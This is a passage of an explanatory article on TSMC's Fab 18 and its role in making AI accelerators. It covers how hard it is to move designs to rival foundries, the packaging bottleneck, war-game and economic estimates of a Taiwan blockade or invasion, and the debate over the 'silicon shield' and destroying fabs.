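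Wei has an obvious interest in discouraging customers from leaving, and five years is probably too long for a customer that has already started. Much of that time goes into developing the process and building capacity, which Samsung and Intel have partly done. Moving a chip design is still technically difficult because it relies on thousands of small standard circuits, memory blocks and connections that the foundry or its partners have tuned for one process. Another foundry's process needs different ones, even if both processes are named for the same number of nanometres. The designer must then produce a new layout, wait months for the first wafers and correct whatever fails. For a large accelerator, this would plausibly take at least two to three years if the foundry has a working process and free capacity.

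Designers have used Samsung before. In 2020 Nvidia had TSMC make its data-centre GPUs and Samsung make most of its gaming GPUs of the same generation. Groq, which designs chips for running AI models, chose Samsung's 4 nm process in 2023. These examples show that a rival foundry can make such products if the designer plans for it from the beginning, but they are weak evidence that Nvidia or Amazon could move a finished N3 design in an emergency.

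High demand may do more than any emergency to bring Samsung and Intel into the market. The analyst who put the question to Wei said several American companies were already talking to them. A company that cannot get enough N3 wafers has a reason to pay for a second design, which would later serve as a backup in an emergency. Such a design would come too late for the accelerators in volume production in 2026.

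### Where the dies become accelerators

A finished die still needs advanced packaging, the step that joins the processor dies and stacks of fast memory on one base. TSMC's main version is called CoWoS. Ordinary chip packaging can't replace it because the connections between the parts are too short and dense. Packages are also growing. In October Wei said that TSMC was already producing packages five times the largest area a lithography machine can print at once, and was developing versions nine and fourteen times that area.

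Packaging is a separate bottleneck. In July Wei said TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that "now it limits my customers' growth", and that the shortage was worse than for wafers. He welcomed EMIB-T, a competing method from Intel, because every accelerator that Intel packages lets TSMC sell more wafers. Intel may become an alternative to TSMC for packaging sooner than for wafers, because customers can keep their TSMC dies. They would still have to design the package for Intel's method.

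As of late 2026, Blackwell wafers made in Arizona most likely still go to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC had no CoWoS plant in the United States when it presented the first Blackwell wafer in Arizona in October 2025. In January 2026 it was still applying for a permit for its first advanced packaging plant in the state, Focus Taiwan reported. TSMC has not announced the opening of a CoWoS line in Arizona since then, and it could hardly have built and equipped one within the year. Amkor, an American packaging company, is building a plant near Phoenix but does not plan to start production before 2028.

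If an accident closed Fab 18 but left Taiwan's packaging plants intact, TSMC could fly in wafers from its Arizona fab and turn them into finished GPUs. If the packaging plants stopped as well, or if aircraft could not reach the island, the Arizona fab could still make Blackwell dies, but Nvidia would have to find another company to package them.

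## What a blockade or war over Taiwan would do to Fab 18

Fab 18 became known outside the chip industry through *Chip War* (2022), Chris Miller's history of semiconductors. Miller wrote that only one company, in one building, could make Apple's most advanced processors. Later retellings often widened this to all advanced chips. The passage that names Fab 18, reproduced in Energy Skeptic's *Book review of "Chip War" and the Fragility of microchips*, is about one phone chip, the A14 in the iPhone 12. Miller wrote that within months the plant had made "well over 1 quintillion transistors" for it. The figure is correct, since Apple sold over 100 million of these phones and each A14 has 11.8 billion transistors. The World Economic Forum (2023) quotes Miller calling the factory the "most expensive factory in the world".

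A blockade or war would affect every TSMC plant in Taiwan at once, so most studies treat the island as a whole rather than singling out Fab 18. Fab 18 is a row of separate production buildings, and in 2020 it was fair to say that the most advanced chips came from that one site. As of late 2026 this is no longer true, because TSMC makes N2 in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, and Arizona shares production of the N5 family. But Fab 18 still makes nearly all N3 chips, which include the newest AI accelerators in volume production.

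### A blockade

A blockade could stop production at Fab 18 without damaging the plant, because Taiwan's fuel has to come by ship. Most of the specialised chemicals, gases and spare parts that a fab needs from abroad are light enough to come by air, and finished chips can leave the same way. How soon production stops therefore depends on how much fuel is in storage and whether aircraft can still fly.

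Taiwan's natural gas would run out first, because it is hard to store. A July report by the Taiwanese broadcaster TVBS, *紐時示警中共「準封鎖」！台灣天然氣僅撐11天 賴總統急兵推* (2026), put the reserve at 11 days or more. The Taipei Times (2026) gave 10 to 11 days for early in the year. *The Iran Conflict Illuminates Taiwan's Unique Energy Security Challenge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gave 12 days of gas, 40 days of coal and 140 days of crude oil. The legal minimum for gas rises to 14 days in 2027. Gas supplied 48 per cent of Taiwan's electricity in 2025 and coal 35 per cent, while power stations burn hardly any oil. TSMC uses 9 per cent of the island's electricity.

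TVBS reported that Chinese coast guard and maritime vessels had extended their patrols off Taiwan's east coast and simulated a blockade, and that Taiwan had responded with energy-crisis exercises. Vigil Consilium's *Can the energy system absorb a prolonged interruption?* (2026), an entry on a small monitoring site, recorded no material change in its review of 22 November.

*Lights Out?* (Cancian, 2025) describes the most detailed public study of a blockade, a series of 26 CSIS war games set in 2028. In 21 of them, project staff held each side to a fixed level of escalation and played through 20 weeks, one week at a time. China's levels rose from boarding merchant ships to using submarines and mines, then to openly attacking shipping, and finally to a wider war with strikes on Taiwan. In the other five games, outside experts played China, Taiwan, Japan and the United States and could escalate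 as they chose. Each week, the staff worked out which merchant ships were available, how many got through, and how their cargo affected Taiwan's power supply and industry.

The games did not model Fab 18 or TSMC. Chips and electronics formed one sector of the economy, and the staff gave it priority for electricity and water. Before playing, they calculated a baseline in which nothing at all reached the island:

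| Week of the blockade | Electricity, compared with before | Chip production |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Nearly unchanged, thanks to stocks | Continues |
| 3 | 73 per cent, after gas runs out | Continues, while other manufacturing falls by half |
| 9 | 24 per cent, after coal runs out | Virtually stops |
| 21 | 17 per cent, after oil runs out | None |

In week 9, even priority for electricity could not keep the fabs running. Only 24 per cent of the usual supply would be left, and TSMC's normal consumption would take more than a third of it, so the government would have to choose between supplying the fabs and supplying homes.

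With two more weeks of fuel in storage and strict rationing from the start, chip production did not fall by half until week 12, and the economy did not largely shut down until week 18. In a third version, with no nuclear power, less coal and more gas, the same two stages came in weeks 3 and 7. Taiwan has since moved towards that version. The main baseline assumed that the last nuclear reactor was still running, but Taiwan closed it in May 2025, as CSIS was finishing the study. Without gas, Taiwan would have 52 per cent of its 2025 electricity supply, before emergency measures such as diverting coal from factories to power stations. Fab 18 could therefore face power cuts well before week 9.

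Partial cuts would also hurt a fab more than one would expect from the percentages. In the games, when electricity fell to 40 per cent of its normal level, the chip and electronics sector lost 44 per cent of its supply and kept producing at a lower rate. But a fab's tools can't run at half power, so TSMC would probably have to shut some phases of Fab 18 completely to keep others going. If a wafer takes about three months, even in the nine-week case TSMC could finish only those that had been in production for a month or more when the blockade began, and it would have little reason to start new ones.

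Cancian's most generous assumption is that import shortages would not limit chip production, because the materials are neither heavy nor bulky. This holds only if aircraft can carry the chips out and bring hazardous chemicals and gases in, if necessary on military flights. Bloomberg Economics (2026), the research arm of the financial news company, instead assumes in its own blockade scenario that no chips leave Taiwan and no inputs for making them arrive. With the airspace closed, production would last only until the first essential chemical or spare part ran out, and TSMC does not publish its stocks.

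In the games, the outcome for industry depended mostly on who was willing to use force. When the Chinese coast guard boarded ships and Taiwan's forces stayed in their own waters, only 13 per cent of the merchant ships got through. When Taiwan's navy and air force attacked the boarding vessels, electricity never fell below 61 per cent and conditions were back to normal by week 14, so the fabs might never have stopped. When China used submarines and mines and Taiwan kept its forces at home, the island had about 30 per cent of the electricity it needed from week 8. American intervention kept the island supplied in most games, but often with heavy losses. In the base version of the wider war, more than 20,000 people died on the side of Taiwan and its allies and more than 13,000 on China's.

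A blockade might also let some chips through. Cancian notes that China could exempt trade across the strait, because Chinese factories turn Taiwanese chips into more valuable products. Fab 18 could then sell to customers in China, but not to the American companies that buy most of the leading accelerators.

Estimates of how long Taiwan could hold out differ widely, partly because they define holding out differently. Domino Theory's *How long Taiwan can keep its lights on* quotes an opposition party adviser who says Taiwan could not last even a month, and cites another expert who expects the reserves to last at least 40 days. CSIS calculates that domestic food and stocks could feed the population for about nine months, but wafer production would stop long before then.

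### An invasion

An invasion would probably include a blockade and cause further losses that a convoy could not remedy. Bloomberg Economics notes that many military targets in Taiwan are close to economic centres, so damage to the fabs may be unavoidable even if China tries to spare them. Power and water could fail, and engineers might not come to work during a siege.

Staff may be harder to replace than buildings. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that much of TSMC's lead lies in its engineering talent and in knowledge that few people have. If China captured Fab 18 intact, it would still need the cooperation of those people and of the foreign companies that supply parts and software for the machines, above all ASML, the Dutch maker of the EUV lithography tools. These companies would almost certainly withdraw support, so even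 an undamaged plant would gradually lose the ability to make N5 and N3 chips.

No war game has quantified the effect of a blockade or war on Fab 18. *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) reported 24 runs of an invasion game, but it examined whether China could occupy Taiwan, not what the island's industry could produce afterwards.

Forecasts of the recovery time range from under two years to more than a decade. The LessWrong essay cites one estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that world microprocessor production would fall to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years. Cancian writes that building comparable fabs elsewhere could take a decade. Twenty months looks too short, because TSMC needs three to five years to build a new fab and bring it to full production in peacetime. Recovery would be much faster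 after a blockade that left the fabs intact. Bloomberg Economics expects that exports would take months to restart if the fabs had stood idle, which is consistent with the time it takes to make a new wafer.

### The cost to the world economy

Bloomberg Economics published its newest full estimates in February 2026. They give the change in gross domestic product (GDP) in the first year:

| Scenario | World | Taiwan | China | United States |
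|---|---|---|---|---|
| War between the US and China | −9.6% | −40% | −11% | −6.6% |
| Blockade | −5.3% | −12.5% | −8.9% | −3.2% |

A war over Taiwan would cost about US$10.6 trillion, and a blockade would cost about US$5.9 trillion on the same base. Bloomberg's 2024 estimates were around US$10 trillion and US$5 trillion. The Public's *A potential war by China over Taiwan would cost the EU* gives a more recent breakdown for Europe, in which the European Union loses about US$2 trillion and German GDP falls by about 14 per cent.

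These results depend on how the model estimates the effect of a chip shortage on the production of other goods. Bloomberg estimates that without Taiwan the world would lose 62 per cent of its capacity for the most advanced logic chips and 31 per cent for less advanced ones. It assumes that industries using chips shrink in step with their supply, since a manufacturer can't finish a car that lacks even one cheap controller. In a blockade, output of advanced electronics outside Taiwan falls by 60 per cent and output of cars and home electronics by 30 per cent. In a war, China also stops exporting its own chips, trade between the US and China ends, and the war disrupts shipping across East Asia. Financial markets take a shock similar to the one after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

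Bloomberg's estimates are high because they assume that both a war and a blockade last a full year. Bloomberg thinks a war could plausibly last a few months and expects a blockade to end much sooner than a year. But its trade data are from 2022, before the AI boom, and it warns that a collapse in AI investment could make the financial shock larger than the model implies. If every industry that uses chips stopped completely, the loss in a war would exceed 15 per cent of world GDP.

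Estimates of the cost depend heavily on their assumptions. In 2022, the Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated that a blockade without lethal force would cost at least US$2 trillion.

All of these figures cover the whole of Taiwan, including the older chips used in cars and appliances. None of the studies estimates the cost of losing Fab 18 alone. That cost would be considerably lower, since shipping, trade with China and Taiwan's other fabs would continue. But the loss would hurt AI much more than cars, which mostly use chips made with older processes.

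### New chips and installed chips

If Fab 18 stopped, the AI chips already in American, European and Chinese data centres would keep running. Chatbots would still work and laboratories could still train models. But most of the growth in computing power would end, along with the supply of replacements for chips that fail.

The supply of AI chips has no spare capacity to make up for such a loss. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, reports that AI companies' leaders consistently name manufacturing capacity for AI chips as the main limit on expansion, and that an executive at Broadcom, which designs Google's chips, pointed to TSMC in particular (CNAS 2026).

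A long stoppage would matter far more than a short one, because the gap in computing power would grow quickly. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, a forum post about AI forecasts, assumes that the world's production of computing power grows 2.25-fold each year. If the installed stock grew at the same rate and production then stopped everywhere, after one year the world would have 1/2.25, or 44 per cent, of the computing power it would otherwise have had, and after two years about 20 per cent. Existing chips would keep working, apart from those that failed. The true gap would be smaller, because Arizona, Samsung, Intel and Chinese fabs would go on producing.

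It is uncertain whether the United States or China would come out ahead, and there is little research on the question. The LessWrong essay argues that the United States might keep much of its lead. China also depends on Taiwan for part of its computing power, and Washington would surely stop selling it chips and crack down on smuggling. American companies would still have the Arizona fab, Intel's production and a larger stock of installed chips. But the war might hardly disrupt China's own chip production, which is weak, while the United States would lose its main source. The essay describes these points as speculative and calls for proper modelling.

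The argument about Arizona also leaves out packaging, which most likely still depends on Taiwan. In a 2027 war, the American advantage would therefore lie mainly in the existing stock of chips, which is large at the start but loses value each year. In a longer war, the balance would depend on whether the United States or China expanded its own production faster. The essay also warns that Beijing might use a blockade to bargain for access to TSMC's output or for looser export controls, without landing troops.

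### Does the plant protect Taiwan?

The idea of a "silicon shield" goes back to a newspaper article by Craig Addison in 2000. McKinney (2024), in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, compares Taiwan's chips to Kuwait's oil, in that they would be so important that the United States would intervene to protect them. China has since come to depend on the same chips, so the harm to its own economy might also deter it from attacking.

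Sceptics reply that China wanted unification long before anyone made semiconductors, and that chips will not decide the matter. McKinney thinks they misunderstand deterrence. A government can want something for historical reasons and still hold back because of the consequences, and TSMC affects what those would be. The chance to seize TSMC could also be a motive for invading. McKinney cites Chen Wenling, a prominent Chinese economist who called for seizing the company in June 2022, but concedes that such examples may not settle the question. They show what some commentators think, not what Xi Jinping thinks. Bloomberg Economics names a Taiwanese move towards permanent separation as the most likely trigger for war, and the risk of a failed invasion as a main reason for China's caution. On that account, chips are a minor consideration, both as a deterrent and as a motive.

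*Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021), an article in the US Army War College's journal, proposed that Taiwan announce it would destroy its own chipmaking machinery if China invaded. China would then gain no fabs by invading and would lose its supply of advanced chips. The destruction was meant to harm both sides, and McKinney says the idea came from a Chinese science-fiction series in which Earth deters an invasion by threatening to expose both worlds to destruction.

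China's Taiwan Affairs Office published a full-page refutation. The reaction in Taiwan was also hostile. In October 2022 the island's security chief said there was no need to blow up TSMC because China could not run the fabs without parts from ASML, and in 2023 the defence minister said Taiwan would not let the United States destroy them. According to McKinney, the minister was answering a distorted version of the proposal, which sources linked to China had spread without mentioning that it applied only to an invasion and left the decision to Taiwan. The security chief's argument does not depend on that distortion. McKinney answers it by saying that Chinese engineers would eventually find workable substitutes, as they have with an older generation of lithography machines, and that telling Beijing the fabs will remain intact comes close to inviting an invasion.

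Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, warned that destroying TSMC would cost the world economy US$2 trillion in the first year. Collins and Erickson, in a report for the Baker Institute (2024), objected that it would make the worst outcome harder to reverse. McKinney replies that an invasion would cause most of this damage anyway, and that a threat deters better if nobody can undo it. This is a fair answer for the first year but a weaker one after that, because an intact plant could shorten the recovery by years if Taiwan survived. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* adds that Taiwan needs chips for its own missiles, and instead favors an embargo on chips for China. The threat is also hard to believe, because a government fighting for its survival would have to destroy the industry it would need afterwards.

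Remote shutdown may ease that last problem. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML could disable its EUV machines remotely and that the Dutch government had rehearsed the possibility. McKinney considers this in some ways a better form of the same threat, because it could disable the machines almost simultaneously and avoid accidental triggering, and because the involvement of ASML and the Dutch government makes it more credible. But it depends on communications that might fail in a war, and McKinney expects it to increase deterrence only marginally.

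The shield also complicates the effort to build fabs abroad. If American companies can get their accelerators from Arizona, Washington has one less reason to defend Taiwan. Domino Theory's *The feedback loop driving the Taiwan crisis* describes a conflict of interest in which the United States wants production at home, while Taiwan wants to remain central to the supply chain. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) takes the more hopeful view that closer cooperation on chips gives the United States a larger stake in Taiwan's security. The United States also has an interest in Taiwan apart from chips, because it is part of the chain of islands that limits the reach of China's navy.

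Fabs abroad mainly affect how much the United States would lose, while China's losses depend more on export controls. McKinney sees a conflict within American policy, because withholding chips from China in peacetime pushes it towards its own substitutes and so leaves it with less to lose in a war.

Those who favour building abroad can answer that the concentration of production meant to deter an attack is also why the losses would be so large if deterrence failed, and that it gives no protection against earthquakes. Production is moving abroad slowly in any case, since N3 production in Arizona is due to begin nearly five years after it began in Tainan.
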